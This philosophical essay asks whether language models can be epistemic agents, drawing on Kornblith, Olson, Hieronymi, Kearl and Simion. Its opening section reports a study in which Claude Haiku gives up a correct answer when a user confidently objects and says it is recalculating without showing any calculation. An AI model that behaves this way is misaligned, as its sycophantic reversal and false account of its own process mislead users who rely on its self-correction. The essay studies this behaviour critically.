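# Whether AI systems can be epistemic agents over their own belief formation and self-correction

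## What epistemic agency means and how a language model produces an answer

Epistemic agency is the control that a believer has over its own beliefs, or over the way it forms them. Philosophers disagree about how much of this control people have, and some think they have none. The question now also arises for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they give answers and often revise them when challenged. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, mentions two reasons to doubt that such a system could be an epistemic agent, but does not try to settle the matter. The system may lack the humanlike understanding that epistemic agency requires, and it may be incapable of intentional action, which any kind of agency may require.

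Huang and Zhang (October 2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, gave models a small program with two counters and asked whether one counter would be above or below a certain number after a given number of rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model made by Anthropic, traced 54 rounds and answered correctly. A scripted user then said, fairly confidently, that the opposite was true and asked again. Haiku wrote that it was recalculating, but it showed no calculation and switched to the opposite answer, giving a new, incorrect value for the counter. When the researchers replayed the conversation without the user's remark, Haiku kept its correct answer.

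The user seems to have changed Haiku's mind, but similar remarks had a different effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more capable model from the same company. When unchallenged, Sonnet showed numerical work in 15% of its second replies. Under four of the six politely worded challenges, that share rose to between 70% and 91%, and at least 84% of the replies with visible work ended on the correct side. In these cases, Sonnet seems to have checked its answer and changed its own mind. Simply counting changed answers would not distinguish the two models. Whether they really differ depends on what counts as control over a belief, and on what happens inside the model between the first answer and the second.

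### Belief and control over belief

To believe something is to take it to be true, which is more than acting as if it were true. Philosophers call the latter acceptance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) notes that people may accept what they do not believe out of politeness, and Haiku's reversal could be something similar. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids having to separate belief from acceptance by measuring "stated belief", the answer a model gives when asked for its view. Stated belief is enough to describe what happened to Haiku, and whether anything behind the statement counts as belief is a separate dispute.

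Direct doxastic voluntarism ("doxastic" means "concerning belief") is the view that one can believe something simply by deciding to, much as one can call up a mental image of a pine tree. Indirect doxastic voluntarism is the view that one can bring about a chosen belief by acting. *A Case for Epistemic Agency* (Olson, 2015) retells the standard example, which comes from the philosopher Richard Feldman. Suppose I want to believe that the lights are on in my office. I go there, flip the switch, see the light, and believe that the lights are on. My decision led me to flip the switch, and ordinary perception then produced the belief. Hardly anyone denies that people can bring about beliefs in this way.

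Most philosophers deny that anyone can believe at will. William Alston argued for this by asking readers whether they could start believing, right now, that the United States is still a British colony if someone offered them $500 million. He reported having no such power and doubted that any human being has it.

Others think the obstacle lies in the concept of belief. Bernard Williams argued that anyone who could believe at will would know they could form a belief regardless of its truth, and so might hold a belief while regarding it as false. That seems incoherent if believing something means taking it to be true. The argument has a gap, since someone might have this ability without knowing it. Jonathan Bennett imagined a people, the Credamites, who sometimes will themselves into a belief and immediately forget how they got it. Pamela Hieronymi's version does not depend on knowing one has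 the ability. She argues that to believe something is to settle the question of whether it is true. A reward for believing it cannot settle that question, because the reward bears on whether the belief would be good to have.

The remaining defenders of direct voluntarism mostly limit it to cases where the evidence does not settle what to believe. Carl Ginet describes a juror who decides to believe that a defendant is guilty when the evidence does not compel either verdict. Blake Roeber describes someone who walks toward a blurred road sign and passes a point where the evidence supports believing and withholding belief equally well. Even if these examples succeed, they show only that people can choose what to believe in such cases, which is little help with a counter whose value follows from the program.

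Olson instead locates epistemic agency in the ability to work on one's doxastic disposition, a standing tendency to form beliefs in a certain way, such as hastily or carefully. The agent's aim is to believe more accurately, not to arrive at a particular belief. Olson concedes that nobody controls the lower-level process that turns evidence into belief, but people can control higher-level processes that affect it, such as deliberating and paying attention. Sonnet's recalculation at least looks like a higher-level process. Judging whether the resemblance goes further requires a rough understanding of how a model produces its words.

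### From weights to words

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large number of simple calculating units connected to each other. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use does not change them. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text that often totals trillions of words. In posttraining, developers train it further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked, so that it responds as an assistant instead of just continuing text.

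When someone uses the model, its input is the context: the instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies, as one sequence of tokens. The network converts each token into a list of numbers and refines these lists layer by layer, mixing in information from the other tokens. The temporary values it computes on the way are called activations. What comes out is a probability for every possible next token, given all those before it:

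P(token_i | token_1, token_2, …, token_{i−1})

The software picks a token, often with some randomness, appends it to the context, and runs the calculation again for the next one.

Haiku's second answer therefore came from the same weights as its first. What differed was the context, which now also held the 54-round trace and the user's objection. *Certainty robustness*, a benchmark paper on challenges such as "Are you sure?", describes the mechanism in the same way: *Certainty robustness* (2026) treats the challenge as a prompt that makes a model process its previous answer as new input. A person who reconsiders an answer remembers having given it. A model in Haiku's position has the transcript. (Some systems keep a little more. To replay conversations with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Huang and Zhang had to reattach an encrypted record of its earlier reasoning.)

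In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) show how much a model's answer depends on that transcript. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then gave it advice from a fictitious second model and asked for a final choice. In some runs the first answer stayed visible in the context, and in others the researchers replaced it with "xx". Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. With the first answer visible and the advice blanked out, it never changed. Seeing its first answer therefore made the model more likely to keep it. Some of the switching in the hidden condition is noise, because random sampling and small differences in wording can change the answer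 without any new information.

Developers now train models to write out a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which becomes part of the context before they answer. Millière and Buckner report that this lets models solve problems with many dependent steps that a single pass through the network cannot handle. Sonnet ran without a separate reasoning mode, but its visible recalculations could work in the same way, since each one becomes input for the next. When the user asserted the opposite verdict fairly confidently, 29.7 percentage points of the resulting change in Sonnet's answers came from replies with written work and 2.2 from replies without it.

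Written reasoning can still mislead. When models in these tests recalculated from scratch, the rounds they wrote down were correct in over 98% of replies. The errors were in the final value, which the models stated after they had stopped writing out rounds. Millière and Buckner also cite evidence that the validity of a trace can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the answer is right. A written derivation is therefore some, but not very strong, evidence of how a model reached its answer.

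### Three places where a change can occur

The smallest change happens within one answer, without further input from the user. A model's reasoning may first point toward "above" and end at "below" because an intermediate result it wrote became part of the input for everything after it.

Haiku's reversal was a change within one context. Geng and colleagues define such a shift as a difference between p(y | x, ∅), the probability distribution over a model's answers y to a question x with nothing else in the context, and p(y | x, c), the distribution after other text c has accumulated. After ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated beliefs had shifted in 54.7% of cases. Grok 4 shifted on 27.2% of political questions after only reading texts. A new conversation starts without that text, and so without the shift, unless the product carries earlier material forward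 in persistent memory.

The third place is the weights, where a change affects every later conversation. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) offers a way to tell an error in the weights from one in the context. Tran took 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had answered wrongly twice in a row. Asking again, up to a fifth turn, corrected two of the errors, and starting a fresh chat corrected none. A fresh chat discards the context but keeps the weights, so an error that recurs there presumably comes from the weights. Stating the correct answer in the conversation corrected 75% to 95% of the errors, depending on the phrasing, but did not change the weights. Tran found the same resistance to re-asking in three other models, all small by the standards of 2026, and larger models may behave differently.

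### Editing a belief and giving reasons for it

Changes in the same part of a model can come about in different ways. Direct editing alters a model's weights or activations from outside to make it hold a particular belief. Training also changes the weights, but through examples and a measure of success.

Philosophers had imagined something like direct editing for people. Vermaire (2022), in *In Search of Doxastic Involuntarism*, describes a "belief pill" that makes whoever takes it believe, a few minutes later, that the lights are on. Unlike flipping the switch in Feldman's light switch example, taking the pill gives the believer no new evidence. A second pill, the "evidential standard pill", instead changes the taker's standards, so that evidence they already had now seems convincing. Vermaire uses the pills to challenge philosophers who say that nobody can form a belief intentionally. They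 reply that swallowing a pill is a way of acquiring a belief, not of forming one, but Vermaire doubts that they can explain the difference.

For a language model, the difference lies at least partly in how the model acquires a belief. An edit that installs a single belief bypasses whatever process the model uses to handle evidence, as the belief pill does, while evidence placed in the context goes through that process. Training is harder to classify because it can change the process itself. It may resemble an education in careful thinking or the second pill.

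Text in the context doesn't always work as evidence, either. Tran found that models changed their answers when the user supplied an answer, and that a plausible wrong answer turned many correct answers into errors. A belief is reasons-responsive if it changes in the right way when the evidence or reasons change, and Haiku does poorly by that standard on the counter task. Someone who simply deferred to a confident user would give up right and wrong answers equally often, but Haiku gave up right ones more often, by 16.5 percentage points in Huang and Zhang's estimate. When the user asked only "Are you sure?", Haiku gave up wrong answers more often, by 17.5 points. The wording of one sentence determined which kind of answer Haiku gave up more often, without any edit to the model.

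This affects how far people can rely on a model's self-correction, because a model that changes its answer after a user objects may have corrected a mistake or just given in. It is also relevant to consciousness, because one proposed indicator, HOT-3, is that a system updates its beliefs in line with its monitoring of its own states.

Responsibility is the oldest issue at stake. If a system has no control over what it believes, blame for its errors would seem to fall on the people who build and use it. Olson sets out a similar argument about humans: if we have a duty to believe in a certain way, we can be held responsible for whether we do. But we can be held responsible only for what is under our voluntary control, and our beliefs are not, so we have no such duties. Olson replies that indirect control is enough for responsibility. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith, who regards epistemic agency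 as a myth, thinks the mechanisms that produce our beliefs leave an agent nothing to do.

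## The argument that beliefs are produced by mechanisms, not by agents

Kornblith (2019), in *Don't Think Twice, It's Alright*, accepts that people reflect on what they believe. Ambardekar, in *On the Epistemic Value of Reflection*, quotes a case from Kornblith's earlier book *On Reflection* (2012), in which a juror at a murder trial considers whether the evidence supports a guilty verdict rather than simply reacting to it. Kornblith thinks the juror only seems to be deciding what to believe. Whatever the juror does while deliberating, a mechanism that the juror does not operate turns the evidence into a belief, just as it would if the juror glanced out of the window and saw rain.

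### The guard and the wand

Kornblith compares believing to airport screening. As Olson retells the comparison, a guard chooses where to move the screening wand but has no control over how the wand responds to what it passes over. Deliberating is like moving the wand, since a person can turn her attention to one piece of evidence or another, or go and look for more. Forming a belief is like the wand's beep. Olson reconstructs the argument behind the comparison in four steps, which come to this:

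1. Deliberation and reflection make us epistemic agents only if we directly control the beliefs that come out of them.
2. At the level where evidence turns into belief, a belief that follows deliberation comes about in the same way as any other.
3. Nobody exercises any agency at that level.
4. So deliberation and reflection do not make us epistemic agents.

Steps 2 and 3 together imply that nobody directly controls the beliefs that follow deliberation, and step 1 then yields the conclusion.

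Step 2 fits ordinary experience. A juror who badly wants to acquit may go over the evidence for days and still end up believing that the defendant did it. Kornblith describes the mechanism in step 3 as responsive to reasons, so it need not be crude, though he allows that it can work badly, as any mechanism can. The argument depends most on step 1, which he supports mainly by asking how we can make sense of agency over belief "if it is not by way of some sort of voluntarism". Anyone with another account of control can answer that question. Olson's answer is that people can control how they form beliefs, much as a guard can search carelessly or thoroughly.

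The comparison also makes step 3 look more plausible than it is. We naturally credit the detecting to the wand alone because the wand is separate from the guard, but a believer's capacity to respond to evidence is part of the believer. If a guard spots a knife with her own eyes, we say she detected it, even though she has no more control over the workings of her visual system than over the wand's circuits.

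Kornblith also thinks that the notion of epistemic agency is not useful. His chapter *Epistemic Agency* concerns Ernest Sosa, who appeals to agency to explain why we can evaluate beliefs as good or bad. Kornblith argues that other parts of Sosa's theory already explain this, so Sosa does not need to appeal to agency.

### The regress

Many philosophers would reply that reflection turns a belief that merely happened to someone into one that she holds responsibly, or that is truly her own. Kornblith objects that this view leads to a regress.

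His first target is Laurence BonJour, who invented a clairvoyant named Norman. Norman wakes up one morning believing that the President is in New York. His clairvoyance is reliable and the belief is true, but he has no evidence that he has any such power. BonJour holds that the belief is unjustified, because Norman has neglected a duty to reflect critically on what he believes. Kornblith asks what happens to people who do their duty. Suppose a New Yorker has read that the President is coming, sees the motorcade on Fifth Avenue, and stops to reflect on her evidence. She may go through a series of beliefs:

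- B₀: The President is in New York.
- B₁: My evidence supports B₀.
- B₂: My evidence supports B₁.

Reflecting on B₀ gives her B₁. But she has not yet reflected on B₁, so by BonJour's rule B₁ is unjustified, and B₀ rests on an unjustified belief. Reflecting on B₁ gives her B₂, which is unjustified for the same reason. Each Bₙ needs a justified Bₙ₊₁, and since she has to stop somewhere, she never justifies any belief.

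The same problem arises for accounts of what makes a mental state one's own. Harry Frankfurt held that a desire for chocolate cake can operate in someone like an alien force, and that it becomes fully hers when she endorses it by wanting to act on it. But she has not reflected on this second desire either, so by Frankfurt's standard it is just another force operating in her. This applies to epistemic agency too, because if a belief needs reflection to be one's own, so does the belief that reflection produces.

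One way to avoid this problem is to weaken the requirement. In *Reflection On*, Smithies develops William Alston's idea that a justified belief need only be stable under reflection, meaning that it would survive if its holder reflected on it. Norman's belief fails this test and the New Yorker's passes, and neither has to form any higher-level beliefs. Animals and small children cannot reflect, so for them Smithies asks whether the belief would survive reflection by an idealized counterpart with the same evidence.

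In *Epistemic Justification and Reflection*, Kornblith objects that Smithies's later version of this view idealizes reflection by removing what it is supposed to idealize. A physicist describing a ball rolling down a slope can usefully ignore friction, but not gravity. Smithies, he argues, ignores the processes by which people actually reflect. Whether or not this objection defeats Smithies's theory of justification, stability under reflection does little to show that believers are agents. Whether a belief would survive reflection depends on how well its basis supports it, not on anything the believer does.

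The regress is a good argument against the idea that reflection creates agency where there was none, but it does not show that there is no agency. If some of a person's beliefs are her own, at least one must be her own without further reflection, and the regress leaves open whether any are. Kornblith recognizes a similar choice in Frankfurt's case. Either our ordinary beliefs and desires were never an obstacle to freedom, or adding higher-order ones makes us no freer than creatures that lack them. He insists only that reflective adults do not differ in kind from children and dogs.

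### What reflection catches and misses

Even if reflection does not create agency, it might still catch mistakes. Kornblith treats this as a question for psychology, and he thinks the evidence is discouraging.

Short-term memory holds only a few items, so people who reflect on a belief never survey all their evidence for it. What comes to mind depends on things like how recent an experience was, which may have nothing to do with how strong the evidence is. Confirmation bias also makes evidence for a belief come to mind more easily than evidence against it. Someone who reviews her reasons will therefore tend to find that they are good. According to Kornblith, she will usually end up more confident but no more accurate.

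A study by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson suggests that people can also be wrong about their own reasons. The researchers asked shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings they preferred, without telling them that the pairs were identical. As Jennifer Nagel describes the results in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the shoppers were more than three times as likely to choose the pair on the far right, which they examined last, as the pair on the far left. Most volunteered something about the look or texture of the pair they chose. Apparently none gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, almost all denied that it had mattered.

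Ambardekar lists other influences that people rarely notice or mention. In one experiment, researchers sent made-up résumés in response to job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more interview callbacks than those with African American-sounding names. Presumably few of the employers would have given the name as a reason for their decision.

In choice-blindness experiments, people explain choices that they never made. As Kornblith describes them, experimenters ask people whether they prefer strawberry or grape jam, or whether they want higher or lower taxes. They then ask one group to explain the choices they made and the other to explain the opposite choices, so someone who picked strawberry has to say why she picked grape. Kornblith gives no exact figure for how many people notice, but says it is "a very small percentage". The rest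 justify the choice they did not make with as much detail and conviction as the first group justifies its real choices. He adds that researchers have ruled out the obvious explanations, such as inattention or a desire to please the experimenter.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people infer how they arrive at a belief or a choice rather than observing it. Kornblith thinks that people make this inference by assuming the process was rational. The explanation they reach is often correct, because the process often was rational, but it is wrong when the process was not, which is when someone looking for her own errors most needs it to be accurate.

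Nagel, an epistemologist with some sympathy for Kornblith's campaign, asks how often reflection actually fails. Her review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses his example of a doctor who reasons carefully about a difficult diagnosis. Kornblith says the reasoning will seem transparent to the doctor, although biases affect how she weighs the evidence and unconscious processes limit which diagnoses she considers. He writes that our attempts to be more accurate are "frequently frustrated" and that reflection is "frequently epiphenomenal", meaning that it often has no effect on what we end up believing. Nagel objects that he never says what "frequently" means. A 1% failure rate would be a problem for someone who thinks reflection gives perfect insight, but someone who thinks only that it usually helps could accept a much higher rate.

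Nagel also objects that Kornblith discusses research on bias at length but leaves out research on the many conditions under which self-consciousness makes people more accurate. If the doctor had no reasonable prospect of catching a mistake by thinking twice, it would be hard to explain why people make the effort. One proposed explanation is that people start to reflect when a judgment feels difficult, and that this feeling is a sign that quick judgment has become less reliable. Nagel adds that the doctor can remember much of what she explicitly considered, while the shoppers had no such deliberation to remember.

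The stockings study also has problems. Nagel notes that people choosing between identical items do not always favor the one on the right. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggested that the order in which shoppers examined the stockings mattered, not where the stockings were placed. The shoppers would have remembered the last pair best, so it may have seemed slightly better to them. In that case they reported their reason honestly and only failed to notice that it arose because their memory of the earlier pairs had faded.

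Kornblith's considered view is more moderate than some of his phrasing suggests. In his later reply to Smithies, he writes that reflective processes are sometimes very reliable, sometimes very unreliable and sometimes largely epiphenomenal. He also warns that people with unreasonable standards can use reflection to form a "protective bubble" around their beliefs. He and Nagel therefore disagree mostly about how often reflection is reliable, unreliable or epiphenomenal, and neither gives an estimate.

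Ambardekar accepts Kornblith's account of the experiments but not the conclusion he draws from them. Checking a belief does not require knowing why one holds it. The juror asks whether the evidence supports a guilty verdict, and the answer does not depend on what first made her suspect the defendant. The subjects in the stockings and choice-blindness studies were bad at explaining their own choices, but that is little evidence of how well they would have checked a fact. Claude Sonnet's recalculations of the counter were checks of this kind, since Sonnet could redo the arithmetic without knowing where its first answer came from. Ambardekar also points out that people often reflect together, while Kornblith's evidence is about individuals. Someone who disagrees with the juror may bring up the evidence that confirmation bias keeps her from remembering.

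### Whether thinking resembles argument

Kornblith now holds the more radical view that the processes behind our beliefs are not even roughly like what we seem to be doing when we deliberate. Counting successes and failures would not settle whether he is right.

When we deliberate, we seem to reason from premises to a conclusion. Jerry Fodor thought the mind works somewhat like this. On his theory, beliefs are sentences in a mental language, and the mind is a computer that derives their logical consequences. Any belief might bear on any other, so revising one would involve all the others. Kornblith argues that no computer could revise beliefs this way. He cites Christopher Cherniak's result that, on certain idealizing assumptions, checking a few hundred sentences for consistency would take until the heat death of the universe.

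It is easy to see where such a figure comes from. If the sentences contain n independent simple claims, each of which may be true or false, then a complete check has to consider

2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2ⁿ

combinations. For n = 300 that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. (Kornblith illustrates exponential growth with a task that takes nine times as long for three times the data. That is quadratic growth, and would be much less of a problem.) He concludes that belief revision must work in some other way. One candidate is association, which David Hume proposed in the eighteenth century and which connectionists later modeled with artificial neural networks.

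The calculation rules out a mind that checks each of its beliefs against all the others, but not one that argues from a few premises at a time and has inconsistencies it has not noticed, which seems closer to how people think. A network can also use both association and argument. Language models are networks that write out arguments, although how much the stated reasoning determines the answer is a separate question.

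### Responding to reasons as a kind of agency

Even if Kornblith is right about the psychology, the mechanisms may still leave a believer something to do, which is to respond to reasons.

Hieronymi's idea that believing is settling a question leads to a view of this kind. A person changes her belief by changing her answer to the question, which Hieronymi calls evaluative control. She distinguishes it from managerial control, which people have over things they act on, as when they rearrange furniture. Someone who flips a switch in order to believe that the lights are on is managing her belief, whereas someone who concludes from the evidence that they are on is exercising evaluative control. A guard has only managerial control over a wand, so Kornblith's comparison leaves out the kind of control that matters most on Hieronymi's account.

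Matthew Boyle likewise treats believing as an exercise of agency, not as something that agency brings about from outside. Roessler, in *Perceptual knowledge and the ‘activity’ of belief*, calls this general position the Activity thesis. Its defenders emphasize that we hold one another accountable for what we believe. We can expect someone to give reasons for thinking that the bus has left, but not for having a headache. Roessler questions whether the defenders have described this practice correctly, because they may have ignored the role of knowledge in it. If the person answers that she saw the bus leave, she seems to be telling us how she knows, and she need not have weighed anything.

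Boyle's version also reintroduces the higher level. *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively* (Melis and Blakey, 2025) quotes his suggestion that rational animals are those that can assess reasons and adjust their beliefs by reflecting on them, even if they do not reflect every time.

In *Epistemic control without voluntarism*, Kearl (2023) does not require even the ability to reflect. He starts with an example of action, in which Tim gets up from his grading to fetch a beer. Tim's movements are an action because his intention starts and sustains them. Kearl calls this intention-level control. He argues that believers have a similar belief-level control, in which conditional beliefs play the role of intentions. A conditional belief has the form "q if p", and Kearl thinks of it as a plan for thinking because it encodes what the believer takes to be evidence for what.

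He illustrates this with an urn that holds 100 balls. Tia draws 99 of them, sees that they are all black, and becomes confident that the last one is black too. She already believes that the last ball is black if the first 99 were, and this conditional belief guides her to the conclusion. If she had held a different conditional belief, she would have drawn a different conclusion. Ham also draws 99 black balls, but then a hammer hits him on the head at an angle that makes him confident that the last ball is black. He has the same evidence and the same confidence as Tia, but his confidence is merely something that happened to him.

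Tia did not choose her conditional belief at will, but it responds to her evidence. Kearl says this is a second kind of control that people have over their beliefs. Intentions work the same way, which answers a skeptic who may feel that a mechanism has now replaced control. Tim's intention controls his movements, but he does not normally form it by first intending to. It responds to what he wants and believes. If agency required people to form every intention by way of a prior intention, there would be no actions either. Kearl concludes that skeptics are wrong to judge belief by intention-level control.

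Kornblith and Kearl disagree less about the mind than their conclusions suggest. Smithies reports that Kornblith distinguishes being sensitive to reasons from thinking of them as reasons. Kornblith finds this sensitivity in animals, such as chimpanzees that fish for termites, and thinks it is enough for justified belief. He could also explain the difference between Tia and Ham, since Tia's belief came from a working mechanism and the hammer bypassed Ham's mechanism. He would find it harder to deny that Tia has control while granting it to Tim. He could say that Tim's intention depends on what Tim wants, while Tia would have reached her conclusion whatever she wanted. That is a real difference between acting and believing, but it seems a poor reason to say that Tia has less control, because we would trust her judgment less if her wishes could change her view of the last ball.

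### People who respond badly

Accounts like these may seem to make epistemic agency too easy to have. Simion defends epistemic agency in *On Exercising Epistemic Agency*, but she calls it "cheap" on the usual accounts, because anyone whose beliefs respond to evidence qualifies. Her main objection is that these accounts are wrong about people who respond badly to evidence.

Simion's example is George, who can respond to evidence but fails to when women speak. When his colleague Anna, an expert, tells him that a claim is false, and Dan, a notorious liar who knows nothing about the subject, tells him that it is true, George believes Dan. If people exercise epistemic agency only when they respond to epistemic reasons, meaning reasons that bear on what is true, then George has exercised none. Simion finds this as strange as saying that a man who drives past a drowning child to get to a party has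 not exercised his moral agency, when in fact he has exercised it very badly.

The complaint applies most directly to Jennifer Lackey, who argues in her work on false confessions that interrogators wrong suspects by interfering with their capacity to respond to reasons. They may bypass it by depriving suspects of sleep, exploit it by lying about the evidence, or subvert it by threatening them with execution. Simion wants to keep these distinctions without excusing George. Her complaint applies less to Kearl, because on his account irrational inferences can still be exercises of agency. If Tia had let her wish for colorful balls affect her conclusion, she would still have been inferring. But Kearl also requires conditional beliefs to respond to evidence, and George's views about whom to trust do not seem to.

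Simion proposes that something a person does is an exercise of epistemic agency if epistemic norms govern it and the person has an unobstructed capacity to respond to the reasons those norms generate. The person does not have to respond well, or at all. An obstruction may lie in the situation, as when a pianist is under water, or in the person's own state. A lie counts as an exercise of epistemic agency, though a bad one, because the liar's capacity is unobstructed. If prolonged torture has blocked a suspect's capacity, the resulting confession does not count.

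George is an awkward case for this proposal. Simion holds that his prejudice blocks his capacity, so he does not exercise it in believing Dan, which is the verdict she objected to in Lackey's account. She distinguishes George from the suspect by the source of the obstruction. George is responsible for his obstruction because he acquired the prejudice through his own agency, while the interrogators imposed the suspect's. This seems right about many prejudices, though less so about those that people absorb as small children.

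Simion's case for epistemic agency as a whole also rests on responsibility. She accepts the skeptics' link between agency and responsibility but argues from responsibility to agency. We criticize people for their beliefs all the time, and they defend themselves by giving reasons instead of saying that the criticism makes no sense. She concludes that we are responsible for our beliefs, which must therefore be exercises of agency. The link is the argument's weak point, because if indirect control is enough for responsibility, as Olson thinks, we can be responsible for beliefs that are not themselves exercises of agency.

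### Whether a state can be an exercise of agency

Another doubt is that a belief is a state a person can be in even while asleep, rather than something she does over time, like running. Chrisman (2017), in *Performance normativity and here-and-now doxastic agency*, notes that philosophers have traditionally thought of beliefs as states, which makes it odd to compare them, as Sosa does, to an archer's shots. Kieran Setiya goes further, granting that we believe things for reasons and that our beliefs change over time, but seeing no other sense in which we are active in believing, judging or inferring.

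Chrisman argues that people exercise agency in continuing to hold a belief. He therefore rejects the reply that forming a belief is the exercise of agency and the belief is just the result. For example, someone may have formed a belief badly years ago but have excellent reasons for it today.

Simion replies that some states, such as sitting in a chair, holding a glass of wine or wearing a hat, involve a person's agency in a way that being tall does not. How a state began does not determine whether it involves agency. A tan may result from deliberate sunbathing, but it then persists without any help from the agent. Someone who happened to fall into a chair may now be sitting there as an exercise of her agency.

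These examples show that a state can involve agency, but not that belief does. Sitting seems to be up to us largely because we can stand up when we want to, and we cannot stop believing something when we want to. A defender of epistemic agency has to say what else makes belief more like sitting than like being tall. Kearl and Hieronymi answer that a belief lasts only as long as the believer's view of the evidence supports it, or as long as she regards the question as settled. Setiya can accept that description and still ask what calling it agency adds. It probably adds at most a claim about responsibility, since we ask people to answer for their beliefs but not for their height.

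### What each view would require of a system

No system, human or artificial, could meet Kornblith's standard. Reviewing its own output gives a program one more mechanism, just as reflecting gives a person one more, but it does not make the program an agent. For Kornblith, the useful question about any such review is when it makes the results more accurate.

Boyle and others tie rational agency to reflection. As Melis and Blakey define reflection, a system must be able to identify its evidence and assess it as evidence, for which it needs concepts such as that of a reliable source. People can reason carefully without doing this. In one common test, they have to say what place they would be in if they passed the runner in second place. Many are inclined to say first and have to think harder to see that the answer is second, but they can work this out without asking whether their evidence supports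 it. By this standard, Sonnet's recalculation was careful reasoning about a program, but not reflection. It would have come closer if Sonnet had asked whether the user's remark was a reason to change its answer.

Melis and Blakey themselves require less for rational agency. They argue that very young children already exercise it when they revise their beliefs in response to evidence, before they can think about evidence as such. An artificial system could presumably qualify in the same way, without any concept of evidence.

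On Hieronymi's account, a system would have agency over its beliefs only if it settled questions, giving answers that expressed its view of what is true rather than what a user would like to hear. Haiku's reversal after a user contradicted it is a doubtful case, because the new answer might have expressed either one. Setiya would add no further requirement, since a system that believed things for reasons would have as much agency over its beliefs as people have.

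Kearl's account requires a system to have beliefs about what is evidence for what, and these beliefs have to guide its inferences. One could test for this by changing what the system takes the evidence to show and seeing whether its conclusions change to match. The account assumes that the system has beliefs, which is disputed for language models. It also rules out some ways of acquiring beliefs, such as direct editing, which would put a model in the same position as Ham after the hammer hit him, even if the new belief is true and the model has good evidence for it.

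For Simion, a system needs an unobstructed capacity to respond to epistemic reasons. If something obstructs that capacity, responsibility depends on where the obstruction came from. George is to blame for his prejudice because he acquired it through his own agency. If training leaves a model unable to take some kinds of evidence seriously, the developers would seem to be responsible, unless the model contributed to its own training.

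## The reply that agency lies in governing how one forms beliefs

Olson bases his reply to Kornblith on a definition of epistemic agency as the motivation and ability to change one's doxastic disposition. This disposition includes how often one's beliefs about a subject are true and how fine-grained they are.

Motivation matters as well as ability. A carpenter learns to sink a nail with one blow simply because her job involves a lot of hammering, and a judge may learn to read people in a similar way. But an apprentice who copies the carpenter in order to get better is improving on purpose. Olson thinks believers can also deliberately improve how they form beliefs.

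### Whisky and Latin

Olson's main example is Campbell, who wants to keep up in conversation with whisky enthusiasts. At first he can do little more than tell scotch from rye. He reads the tasting notes for each scotch he drinks, learns the jargon, and pays close attention to what he smells and tastes. Eventually he can form beliefs about a whisky's age, its region and how the distillery casked it from just a sip.

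Campbell decides to read, drink and pay attention, and as a result he comes to believe that a particular whisky comes from a particular region without ever deciding to believe it. Unlike Feldman's man at the light switch, he does not know in advance which belief he will end up with.

Some of his improvement comes from new information, such as the tasting notes, but he also gets more out of the same whisky. Olson makes the same point about Judy, an excellent judge of character. Someone who imitated her patience and impartiality would better understand the testimony and body language already in front of her, without needing further evidence about the people she met. If self-improvement were only collecting more evidence, it would be hard to distinguish from moving Kornblith's wand to another spot.

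Changing a disposition need not take years. In Olson's example, Sophie, a second-year philosophy student, overhears an older student say "ad hoc" when he means "ad hominem". She comes to believe that "ad hoc" names the fallacy of attacking the person instead of the argument. When she uses the phrase this way, her classmate Carrie corrects her. Sophie argues, finds out that she was wrong, and decides to be more careful about how she weighs different kinds of evidence. Her judgments are much less hasty from then on.

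The philosopher John Turri suggested to Olson that this looks like direct doxastic voluntarism, since Sophie's decision immediately affects what she believes. Olson disagrees, and he seems to be right, because her decision does not settle any particular question, and what she believes the next time she overhears something will still depend on the evidence. The example is weaker in another respect, because Olson stipulates that her resolution works, though many people resolve to be less hasty and then carry on as before.

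### Learning to use the wand

Olson uses Kornblith's airport comparison against him by pointing out that there are good and bad guards. If a guard misses a knife, the wand may be faulty, but she may also have used it badly or failed to adjust it properly. She can learn to use it better, and once she understands how it works, she may be able to improve it. The detecting still happens inside the wand, but the guard is partly responsible for how well the screening goes.

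Improving the wand is the closest match to what Campbell did. A guard who improves the wand affects how it will respond to everything afterward, whereas moving it affects only what it passes over now. Campbell's trained palate is part of the mechanism that produces his beliefs about whisky, and he changed that mechanism without ever controlling it directly.

Olson compares heart rate with hair growth to show that a mechanism can be open to this kind of influence. A person cannot make her heart beat 72 times a minute by willing it, but she can raise her heart rate by sprinting, and if she jogs regularly to lower her resting heart rate, she may succeed. She has no comparable influence over how fast her hair grows. Both processes are mechanical, so we cannot infer which of them belief formation resembles just from knowing that it is mechanical too.

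Sprinting, like flipping the light switch, produces a particular result for the moment, while jogging, like Campbell's training, changes how the heart behaves even when the jogger is not thinking about it. The comparison shows that indirect control over belief formation is possible, but whether people have much of it depends on how typical Campbell and Sophie are.

### Ordinary agency with an epistemic goal

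Olson takes seriously an objection from two referees, who point out that everything Campbell does can be described without epistemic terms. On this description, he reads, drinks and concentrates, and the belief happens to him afterward. Kornblith could accept all of this and still say that Campbell's agency is not epistemic. The thesis *Against Epistemic Agency* defends a similar skepticism more generally, arguing against four common accounts of a distinctly epistemic kind of agency that people exercise directly over their beliefs.

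Olson replies that the goal makes the agency epistemic. If Campbell is trying to form more accurate and detailed beliefs, and he is an agent in that effort, then he is an epistemic agent. Olson concedes that this is just normal agency directed at an epistemic end. He is even willing to grant that there is no agency "within the strictly epistemic domain", and that his dispute with Kornblith is in some sense about words.

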